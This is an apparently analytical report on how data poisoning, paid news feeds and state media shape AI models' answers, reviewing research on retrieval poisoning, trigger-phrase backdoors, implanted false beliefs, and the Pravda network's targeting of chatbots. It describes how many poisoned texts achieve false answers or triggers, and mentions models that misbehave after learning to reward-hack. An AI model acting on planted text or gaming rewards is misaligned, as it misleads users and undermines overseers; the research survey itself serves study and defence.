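Most research on retrieval poisoning tries to make models give false answers. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five texts per targeted question to the pool of documents that models retrieve from, which in one test held 2.7 million others. The models then gave the chosen wrong answer, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, to 90 to 97% of the targeted questions. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reported success with a single text per question.

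These rates can't be compared directly with a stance score of +0.4, because they count how often a model repeated a particular falsehood, while the stance score averages answers that may have gone either way. True documents seem to give less control over an answer than false ones, partly because genuine arguments for the other side remain in the prompt. But they are much harder to object to than a falsehood about who runs OpenAI, which is easy to disprove.

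Poisoning can also target training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents trained the models to write gibberish when a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were too few to do this. About 250 were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

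This does not mean that 250 newspaper articles could change what a model believes. Gibberish contains no claim to believe, and the trigger affects only users who type the phrase. Little else in the training data contains a rare phrase, whereas a model trained on articles against rent control also learns from everything else in the data about rent control.

Planted triggers may not last either. In a related test, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. They did not test whether triggers survive post-training.

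An experiment that used no rare phrase came closer to changing a belief. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave four small models extra training on 100 negative question-and-answer pairs about a public figure and 100 mixed pairs on other subjects. The models answered 73 to 88% of new questions about that person negatively, while most of their answers on other subjects were positive. The slanted pairs made up half of the extra training, a far larger share than any publisher has of a model's initial training data. The result is therefore more relevant to post-training than to initial training.

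### Training a belief into a model

Safety researchers sometimes give a model a false belief on purpose, for example to see how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. They write thousands of articles, textbook pages and other documents that treat the false claim as true, then train the model on them. Their results are the best available evidence of how much text it takes to change a model's beliefs.

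Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant false claims, for example that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They measured how deeply the model held each belief by testing whether it affected related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, whether the model defended it when challenged, and whether the model represented it internally in much the same way as facts from its original training.

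The models usually maintained plausible claims while a second model argued against them for four turns, and longer reasoning made little difference. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this rule in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The beliefs typically appeared after a short period of extra training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long and all reinforcing one claim. Hardly any newspapers publish thousands of articles asserting the same claim, and in initial training their articles are mixed with trillions of tokens from elsewhere. A feed used in initial training is therefore unlikely to change a model's view of a widely discussed question.

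One-sided supply could matter more for recent events. Slocum and colleagues implanted claims about events dated after the models' original training, and could not distinguish them from true statements in a strict test of the models' internal activity. Nothing in the earlier data contradicted these claims. The first outlet to report an event has a similar advantage, at least until others publish their own accounts.

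The apparent credibility of the documents made almost no difference to how well models learned a claim, whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. By contrast, outlets' names had a strong effect when Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between articles. A respected name may therefore help a supplier more in retrieval than in training. In training, variety mattered more than credibility. Paraphrases of a single text were enough for direct questions, but models applied a claim in other contexts much more often if the documents were varied. A newspaper's ordinary coverage of a subject, in news reports, interviews and columns, provides this variety.

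Models hold on to a claim in the prompt much less firmly than one they were trained on. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in the instructions of a small model, Qwen3 8B. On simple questions, only 9% of its answers used the fact without naming the prompt as the source. Special training on 10,000 other facts raised this to 86%, but the model still abandoned the fact under pressure more easily than models trained on it. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that models often abandoned prompted claims in a debate. So a retrieved article can determine an answer while leaving the model fairly willing to attribute the claim or reconsider it. Readers benefit from this only if the assistant shows them the attribution.

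It is less clear how long trained beliefs last. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (cheating to get a high score on a task) as acceptable. The model then expressed this view consistently, even when challenged. Models that learn to cheat in training often start to behave badly in other ways, and the researchers hoped that the new belief would prevent this. But after learning to cheat, the models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without them. When other documents linked cheating to particular ethical views, a connection the model had not made before, the models adopted those views after learning to cheat.

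That experiment concerned attitudes rather than news, but it suggests that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. If so, a supplier would have the most influence on subjects the model has learned little about. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether the effects of such training survive later stages. In one study they lasted through further training with rewards, and in another they tended to disappear when the model was trained to reason. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers can't assume a model believes an implanted fact.

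Implanting a belief can also damage unrelated knowledge. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents that described invented companies and people as real. The model then gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film Blade Runner, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3% before the training. The figure was only 18% when the researchers instead trained an earlier version of the model, from before post-training, and transferred the changes to the finished one. Ordinary journalism doesn't present invented companies and people as real, so it may not have this effect. But the result does suggest that the stage at which a company trains on a supplier's text affects what the model believes about subjects the text doesn't cover.

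### Paid feeds and poisoning, point by point

The table compares an ordinary paid feed with poisoning by an outsider.

| Point | Ordinary paid feed | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of the AI company | Yes, in a contract | No |
| Concealment | The company knows the supplier; users may not know about the contract | The poisoner hides from the company and its users |
| Intent | To earn money and inform or persuade readers | To control what the system does |
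| Falsity | Mostly true, possibly one-sided | Often false or meaningless, sometimes true |
| Material needed | No target; influence on an answer grows with the supplier's share of the topic | One to five texts for a false answer, a few per topic for a shift in stance, about 250 for a trigger |
| Persistence | Ends when the text leaves the pool, but can remain in trained weights | The same |
| Traceability | Delivery records link each text to its supplier | The author is usually hard to identify |
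| Remedy | Add other sources, renegotiate or end the contract | Find and remove the texts, and possibly retrain the model |

The clearest difference is that an AI company consents to a paid feed but not to poisoned data. Its users haven't given that consent. Someone who asks about rent control has not agreed to read a summary of one landlord-friendly newspaper, and may not know that the assistant's maker pays for the newspaper's content. The company's consent to a feed also doesn't cover everything in it. Marketers plant advertising on Reddit, for example, and neither Reddit nor the AI companies that license its posts agreed to carry it.

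Intent and falsity are less reliable guides. A government can publish propaganda under its own name without making any false statements. A respected newspaper can print a serious error in good faith, and that error may do more harm than a planted document that nobody retrieves.

A text's influence on an answer is much easier to trace in retrieval than in training. In retrieval, an operator can check which documents were in the prompt and test the answer again without them. For trained models, Min and colleagues built an audit that looks for answers that are unusually uniform and differ from those of other models. It flagged answers on nine of twelve sensitive topics across five models. The audit doesn't show whether someone caused the pattern deliberately or it came from ordinary bias in the training data. To find out, an investigator would need records of what the company trained on. A paid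 feed makes such records easier to keep, but even a complete list of a supplier's articles would not prove that they caused the model's stance.

The right remedy also depends on whether the material is true. A company should delete a planted text claiming that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. But deleting accurate articles against rent control would remove evidence that users may need, so it is usually better to add good articles from the other side. Adding articles also costs less than retraining, and it works even before the company knows whether anyone meant to mislead it.

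### Whether a deliberately slanted feed is poisoned

A hypothetical case is harder to classify. The owner of a licensed newspaper also owns thousands of rented flats, and tells the editors to produce 30 articles against rent control so that AI assistants will argue against it. The editors do so, and every article is true.

There is a good argument that this is poisoning, because the owner has placed material in the retrieval pool to make the assistant behave in a certain way, which is what the definition requires. Having permission to supply text does not rule out poisoning, since Zou and colleagues count an insider who adds malicious texts to a company's private database among the possible attackers. The AI company agreed to buy journalism, and it would probably have refused articles commissioned to steer its product. The newspaper's contract also doesn't make a one-sided answer any better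 for the tenant who gets it. Nor does the truth of the articles excuse the owner, since true documents were enough to shift every model in the stance experiment.

The argument against calling one-sided supply data poisoning is that newspapers have always chosen stories to persuade people, and the AI company could read this one before signing. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who needs to stay hidden, but a newspaper that campaigns against rent control on its front page hides nothing. If intending to influence assistants were enough to make someone an attacker, the term would also cover a columnist who hoped that ChatGPT would quote her and a charity that rewrote its website to make it easier for assistants to use. AI companies could also use the accusation of poisoning to drop suppliers whose politics they disliked.

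Both arguments are partly right, and deception is probably the best place to draw the line. If the newspaper prints the 30 articles for its own readers and discloses the owner's property interests, the AI company gets what it agreed to buy. The feed is slanted, so the assistant should look for other sources, but "poisoning" is the wrong word. If the newspaper sends the articles only through the feed, or conceals why it wrote them, the company has not agreed to what it receives, and the newspaper is using its contract to do what an outsider would have to do by stealth.

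Some cases are still unclear. The newspaper might publish all 30 articles openly but write twice as many as its readers want, because it knows that assistants will retrieve them. Comparing the feed with the public website would reveal articles that only the AI company received, but not an instruction that the owner gave in a private meeting. Proving this kind of poisoning would probably take a leaked document or a witness from the newsroom.

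## State media: supply that is free because a government pays

State media are news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. Many of them publish everything online for free because a government pays for it and they don't depend on readers for their income. AI companies can therefore collect their articles without the contract or payment that a paid feed requires. Research from 2026 found a lot of this text in training data on some political subjects and in some smaller languages. It also found that training on this text can make a model's answers more favourable to the government behind it. When other publishers block crawlers, state-controlled outlets make up a larger share of the text that AI companies can still collect.

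### Scripted news in Chinese training data

The Publicity Department of China's Communist Party sends newspapers scripted articles to print. In *State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 study in Nature, Waight, Yang and colleagues collected 530,694 articles that newspapers had printed from these scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and called the combined set state-coordinated media.

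The researchers then searched for this text in CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with the text that human readers would generally suspect copying. More than 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language pages (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

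Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites. The rest were on other websites that had copied or quoted the text, so a developer who excluded the official sites would still train on most of it.

AI companies don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised text from state-coordinated media. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of such media. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. The text was therefore probably in their training data, though this test does not show that it changed their answers.

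### What further training did to answers

To measure the effect on answers, the researchers further trained copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other Chinese web pages. They compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of the original model.

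After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model did in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets had a smaller effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model said that China is a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy".

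The 80% figure shows how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. Llama 2 had also seen little Chinese text before, and the scripted articles came last in its training. Recently added documents influence a model more, so the researchers urge caution in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

Like the other experiments with extra training, this one is therefore more relevant to post-training than to initial training. A large newspaper publishes 6,400 articles within months, but the scripted articles are easier for a model to learn because they repeat the same phrases about the same institutions, while newspaper reporters write in their own words on many subjects.

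### The same question in two languages

The further training had its largest effect on questions asked in Chinese. If commercial models had learned from similar text, their answers should also be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues had nine research assistants compare pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one to a Chinese prompt and one to an English prompt, unlabelled and translated into the same language. For questions about China, the research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance.

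The gap also appeared with real people's questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and it was larger in bigger models. An AI judge rated the Chinese version more favourable in 69% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus.

The researchers extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often models' answers were more favorable to its government in that language than in English. These models have since been retired, but Good Authority reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

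This result is a correlation. People in a country with little press freedom may write more favourably about their government for reasons other than state media, such as fear or national pride, and a model would learn from that text too. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains all six. Their argument is reasonable for China, where they traced the text and tested its effect, but less certain for the other countries. They have no evidence that governments intended to influence AI models.

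A model adapted for one language community doesn't always reflect that community's political views. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested four models built on the same base but adapted for different language communities. They asked the models about ten disputed wartime narratives, such as Russia's claim to Crimea, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most firmly. These results show that developers have to test a model in each language. They don't contradict the Nature study, which concerns the language of the question and the text of state media.

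### 118 million articles from 136 countries

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) looks at state media far beyond China. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, extracted from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training datasets also made from Common Crawl. The list of outlets comes from State Media Monitor, a project that rates how much control governments have over media outlets. The researchers merged the project's seven ratings into two groups: controlled outlets, such as Xinhua and Russia's RT, and editorially independent ones, such as the BBC.

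In English, the share of state media pages from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. But state media as a whole never exceeded about 0.6% of all pages. Multiplying the two shares shows what changed:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.36% × 39% ≈ 0.14% | 0.19% × 93% ≈ 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.36% × 61% ≈ 0.22% | 0.19% × 7% ≈ 0.01% |

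Controlled outlets hold only a slightly larger share of the English web data than in 2013, while independent state media have almost disappeared from it. The change came in two steps. In 2016, controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages held steady. From late 2024, independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the second step to publishers opting out of web crawlers, as the BBC has done with AI companies' crawlers. They infer this from the page counts, and changes in what Common Crawl collects may also have contributed.

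The 93% does not mean that governments control 93% of the news in training data. Li and colleagues did not include private newspapers or calculate state media's share of news pages alone. A company with licences may also have a lot of independent journalism that never appears in Common Crawl. The imbalance matters most to developers who rely on open data because they can't afford licences.

### What counts as controlled

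The researchers applied State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings to every year. This matters most for the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. State Media Monitor reclassified the agency from independent to controlled in 2025, so even a Voice of America article from 2013 counts as controlled. The reclassification affects about 9 million pages, or 12% of the English-language state media pages in the dataset.

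The trend also holds with the 2022 ratings. The controlled share rises from 33% to 82%, and the independent outlets' share of all English pages falls to about a seventh of its 2013 level, instead of about a sixteenth.

The label also covers very different outlets. Qatar's Al Jazeera counts as controlled, and so does Radio Free Asia, which has long reported critically on China. A high controlled share therefore means that governments have power over the outlets, but the outlets may support different governments and may report accurately.

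### Languages with few other sources

State media matter more in languages with little other text online. They supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, and in each of these languages more than half of the state media pages come from controlled outlets. State media also supply 7.0% of pages in Hausa, a West African language, but 97% of those come from independent outlets, which governments fund without controlling what they publish.

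For Chinese, Li and colleagues put the share at only 0.2%, which seems to contradict the 1.64% in the Nature study. But they counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues matched text wherever it appeared:

1.64% × 12% on known government or news sites ≈ 0.2%

The datasets and lists of sites differ, so the close agreement is partly luck. Still, counting websites misses most copies of state-coordinated text.

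### Retrieval on disputed territories

State media can also affect answers through retrieval. In 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, Li and colleagues asked four models which claimant country each territory belongs to. They asked about each territory in English and in the languages of the countries claiming it. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B, which are now several generations old.

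One version of the system searched only state media from the country whose language the question was in, so a question in Russian retrieved only articles from Russian outlets. The other searched the outlets of all the claimants. The researchers ran both versions with articles in the countries' own languages and with articles in English, which governments mostly aim at foreign readers.

To measure bias, they compared answers in the language of the country that controls the territory with answers in the other claimants' languages. They scored each answer by whether it agreed with Wikipedia:

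bias = (agreement in the controlling country's language − agreement in the other languages) ÷ agreement in the other languages

For example, if 80% of a model's answers in the controlling country's language matched Wikipedia, and 40% of its answers in the other languages did, the bias would be (80 − 40) ÷ 40 = 100%. Llama and Command-R had biases above 100% when they retrieved only one country's English-language articles. The models' answers differed less across languages when the retrieved articles were in the countries' own languages. Li and colleagues suggest that the English articles may be more polarising, that biased claims may influence the models more in English, or both.

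Searching all the claimants' outlets together made every model's answers more consistent across languages, but it also produced the least agreement with Wikipedia. Retrieving from state media lowered that agreement in 8 of 16 tests and raised it in 2. Retrieving from Wikipedia itself raised it in 7 of 8, which is unsurprising because the test treats Wikipedia as correct. An assistant that searches the outlets of every government in a dispute gives more even-handed answers than one that searches a single government's outlets, but its answers are not necessarily more accurate.

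One side may also publish far more than the other. A case study of Russia and Ukraine covered 215,984 English-language articles from Russian-controlled outlets but only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. Russian outlets typically write that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets write that Russia "annexed" it. On most Crimea topics, Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99% of the facts. An assistant that searched these articles without balancing the two sides would mostly find the Russian version.

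### The Pravda network

State media usually publish under their own names, but the Pravda network hides its origin behind about 150 websites that look independent, many with names that suggest local news. It republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages, and it produced an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads these articles. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, and concludes that the network writes for AI models rather than people.

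NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of the 450 answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no useful response in 18%. In 56 answers, they linked to false stories on the network's sites.

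*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, disputes this account. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for trying to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting even answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In April 2025, the study tested four chatbots by putting 13 prompts to each several times from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to the Pravda network, mostly while questioning its claims.

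All 34 answers with such links came from prompts about narrow or obscure claims. The study attributes the links to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and finds little evidence of successful manipulation. But it used only 13 prompts, which are too few to settle the matter even though the researchers repeated them.

The two explanations are compatible, as Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, also argues. Anyone who invents an event creates a data void, because reliable outlets have no reason to report on something that never happened. NewsGuard asked the ten chatbots why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform. He hadn't, and the app had never been available in Ukraine. The network's articles about the supposed ban had little competition, and six of the chatbots repeated the claim.

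Later tests gave very different rates, largely because they asked different questions:

| Date | Questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network, some in prompts designed to produce misinformation | 33% |
| April 2025 | A mixture of well-known and obscure claims | 5% |
| July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet | About 17% |
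| October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 70 to 71% |

The July test, by the British think tank Demos, covered 3,000 answers from five models. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, 52% of the answers refuted the claims outright, but another 31% used the outlet's narratives without mentioning their source. The October test, reported in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), examined Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. It counted contested claims as well as false ones, which raises the rate. GDI, which compiles lists of sites to exclude, suggests that such a list might help.

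*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026) reports that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested, especially when people ask general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier alarm mainly to tests with too few models and questions.

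These findings fit together if the problem is severe but confined to rare subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbots repeat false claims in 70% of answers on data voids and 1% of all others, and that 2% of questions fall into a void:

(2% × 70%) + (98% × 1%) ≈ 2.4%

A typical user would seldom meet the propaganda, while someone asking about an obscure local rumour usually would.

### Whether the propaganda reaches the weights

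Most of these answers probably relied on web search. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked at training data instead. The web archive Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's main English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models, but each monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, and AI companies filter the archive before training.

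The lab could not test whether any model had learned the network's articles, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, had a knowledge cut-off of December 2023. The model did reproduce an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word when given the article's opening sentence. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The archive lacks the text of some pro-Chinese sites, because that text loads through a script that the crawler does not run.

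### Contracts to influence chatbots

Some governments have gone further and hired firms to influence what chatbots say. In September 2025, the American firm Clock Tower X registered as a foreign agent working for Israel. Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, runs the firm. Its contract, which US law requires it to file with the Justice Department, came through the German branch of the advertising group Havas.

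The contract was worth $6 million and covered a campaign against antisemitism in the United States. Most of the money was apparently for ordinary publicity. At least 80% of the content had to be aimed at young audiences on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, with a target of at least 50 million views a month. The firm also agreed to create websites and content that would produce "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", meaning it would publish material for chatbots to find, in the hope of changing how they presented the subject.

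No published test appears to show that the campaign changed any chatbot's answers. The target for views counts people who saw the material, so it can't show this either. Showing a change would require comparing answers from before and after the websites appeared.

Russia's efforts are covert. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under American, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation campaigns. The firm planned networks of reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence search engines and chatbots. It proposed about 200,000 web pages for Germany alone. For Armenia, it planned sites resembling Wikipedia with misleading material about politicians, and at least three went online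 before their hosting company blocked them.

The documents are good evidence of intent but not of success. A firm like this also has a reason to exaggerate its influence, since its budget depends on that influence.

Neither campaign needed a contract with an AI company. The Israeli one was at least traceable, because American law also requires a registered agent to label the material it distributes for a foreign government. A chatbot summarising that material could easily leave out the label.

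### Whether paying independent publishers restores the balance

Waight and colleagues point out that state outlets can stay free while independent newspapers, which need the income, put up paywalls or sue AI companies. Licensing deals could correct this imbalance, because an assistant no longer has to rely on whatever governments give away if its developer pays newspapers for access. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* also recommends more support for quality journalism, to fill the gaps that propaganda exploits.

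The objection is that licensing replaces one selected set of sources with another. AI companies choose which publishers to pay, and so far they have mostly chosen large ones in rich countries. Open training data already leans left. The datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined held 1.7 to 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, and the models' views correlated with those in the data at 0.88. If the licensed newspapers mostly agree about trade or migration, training on more of their articles could move a model further towards their view.

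In the Nature study, Waight and colleagues expect any institution, not just authoritarian governments, to influence models this way if it publishes a great deal, phrases its main ideas consistently and dominates a language with little other text. A small case study of official vaccination schedules suggested that public health authorities also influence models. A publisher that owned most of a small country's newspapers could meet the same conditions.

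Licensing is a form of selection, as the objection says, but the two sets of sources are not equivalent. A thousand newspapers that print the same government script provide about as much evidence as one. Competing newspapers have separate reporters and a reason to expose one another's mistakes, and they can contradict their own government. An exclusive licence would lose most of this advantage, because it depends on having several newspapers.

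Filtering out state media is cheaper than paying publishers, but it also removes useful text. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde trained a model for 34 European languages. Tilde first removed websites that European authorities link to propaganda, but still found anti-Ukrainian material in the Russian text. It then sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. A filter like this also removes independent reporting on the war by Russian exiles, which would help the model recognise propaganda. A model also needs some state media in its training data to explain accurately what a government claims.

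Paying independent publishers is therefore the better remedy, provided the money goes where independent text is scarce. Most current deals send it elsewhere. Another licence with a large English-language newspaper adds text in a language that already has plenty of private journalism, and doesn't help someone who asks a question in Turkmen. A contract with a Belarusian newspaper in exile would cost far less and probably change more answers.

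## Disclosure, equal treatment and audits as safeguards

Around 2000, website owners could pay several search engines to rank their sites higher or add more of their pages to the index. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked the companies to tell users about such payments. No regulator has set an equally clear rule for paid data feeds, and the FTC's fits them badly because the AI company now pays the supplier. Newer rules cover some of the ways a contract could affect an answer, but outsiders can rarely check whether a contract has done so. The most direct way to check would be to compare an assistant's answers with and without one supplier's feed.

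### Paid inclusion in search engines

In 2001, the consumer group Commercial Alert complained to the FTC about seven search companies, including AltaVista and Microsoft. FTC staff (2002) replied by distinguishing two practices. In paid placement, a website pays for a higher rank than relevance alone would give it. In paid inclusion, it pays to enter the index when the search engine might otherwise have left it out or added it later. Some programmes sold more frequent crawling or coverage of pages deeper in the site. A paid feed gives a supplier similar advantages, since its articles can arrive sooner and more completely.

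The staff wanted a clear label on every result whose rank had been paid for. They were more lenient about paid inclusion, because it can help users by adding sites to the index. They still said search engines should explain how they chose sites, and give a prominent notice if payment distorted the ranking. The staff recommended no formal action, although they thought that none of the named companies using paid inclusion disclosed it adequately. They cited a survey in which 60% of American internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently. Once they knew, 80% considered disclosure important.

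A journalist complained in Search Engine Land's *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance* that the guidance was poorly enforced. In June 2013, the FTC sent new letters to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones because, it said, paid results had become harder to recognise. Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After “Decline In Compliance”* notes that the FTC now described a result as advertising if it was either included or ranked because of payment. But Mary Engle, the FTC official responsible, told the site that not every listing needed its own label if users could tell that all the results had been paid for. In 2023, FTC staff applied the principle to AI, writing that people should know if a commercial relationship leads an AI product to steer them to a website or product.

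In her covering letter, Engle (2013) asked search engines to make clear whether results depended on "payment by a third party". The comparison with paid feeds fails here because the AI company pays the publisher, whereas websites that bought inclusion paid the search engine. The search engine therefore earned more by listing those websites. An AI company may want to use a publisher's text as much as possible or, if it pays per use, as little as possible. Labelling the publisher's article as an advertisement would also mislead readers. A newspaper doesn't label a story it buys from the AP as an advertisement, because the AP hasn't bought the space.

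But a supplier can also pay for prominence by accepting a lower price for its feed. If a publisher could sell its feed for $10 million a year but accepts $7 million in return for a promise that its articles will rank higher, it has in effect paid $3 million a year for placement. OpenAI's Preferred Publisher Program, as Adweek described it, combined payments to publishers with priority placement. For paid feeds, asking whether an arrangement distorts the ranking, as the FTC did in 2002, is therefore more useful than asking who paid whom.

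### Ranking rules in Germany and Britain

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty has applied since November 2020 to media intermediaries with at least a million monthly users in the country. These are services, such as search engines, that select and display other companies' journalism without combining it into a product of their own. They must publish their main criteria for selecting and ranking content, and must not discriminate against journalistic outlets whose visibility depends heavily on these services. Discrimination includes systematically departing from the published criteria without good reason, and using criteria that directly or indirectly hinder an outlet unfairly.

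If the treaty applies to ChatGPT, a hidden bonus for Axel Springer would probably violate it. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have settled whether it does. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT falls outside the definition because it combines the articles it reads into a text of its own. AI Overviews are an easier case because they are part of a search engine. Even for them, the media authorities usually need a complaint from an affected outlet, which is hard to make when the bonus is hidden.

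In 2020, Google agreed with Germany's federal health ministry to show text from the ministry's health portal in prominent boxes above the search results for many diseases. NetDoktor, a commercial health site, sued, and in February 2021 a Munich court used German competition law to block this preferential arrangement. The case was unusually easy to bring because anyone could see the boxes.

Britain has the clearest rule on licensed publishers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose special requirements on Google because of its power in the search market. Under the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must rank unpaid results without considering whether a publisher has "commercial or contractual arrangements" with it. The rule covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and takes effect on 17 December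 2026. Some respondents to the consultation wanted the rule to name AI licences, but the CMA replied in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) that the wording already covers them.

The rule protects licensed publishers as well as their competitors. Google pays some publishers according to how much they contribute to its AI answers, so it could save money by ranking them lower, which would also break the rule.

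But the rule doesn't remove the advantage of access. Relevance is an objective criterion, so Google could still rank a licensed newspaper's full report above the opening lines of a paywalled competitor's. Google must also explain how it ranks results and give at least 30 working days' notice of changes that publishers can respond to. But it may withhold details that would help people manipulate the results, so a publisher still won't learn how much weight its articles get. The rule covers only AI features within Google's search service, not ChatGPT, Claude or the separate Gemini assistant.

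A second British rule, the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), has since June required Google to let publishers control how its generative AI uses their content. Google must also credit publishers accurately and tell them how users engage with their content in AI features. Publishers can now keep their articles out of AI Overviews, which the CMA expects to help them negotiate content deals. Controls for individual pages will take longer, because Google was given nine months to introduce them, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*.

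The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) objected that the draft rules did not address the causes of Google's market power. If that is right, many publishers may still be afraid to withdraw. Those that do will raise the citation shares of the publishers that stay, as the BBC's block probably raised the Guardian's share on ChatGPT.

### Training data, federal purchases and undisclosed aims

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The official template asks developers to name the websites they scraped the most text from. For commercially licensed material, they only have to state that they have licences and what type of content the licences cover. A newspaper whose articles a developer scraped without paying may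 therefore appear by name, while a paid supplier does not. The summary also leaves out text that an assistant retrieves when answering but was not trained on, which is where a feed of current news has the most effect.

In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Under guidance from December 2025, agencies must put these principles into their contracts. The order covers only framing that a developer intends, so a model could comply and still repeat the slant of a licensed newspaper.

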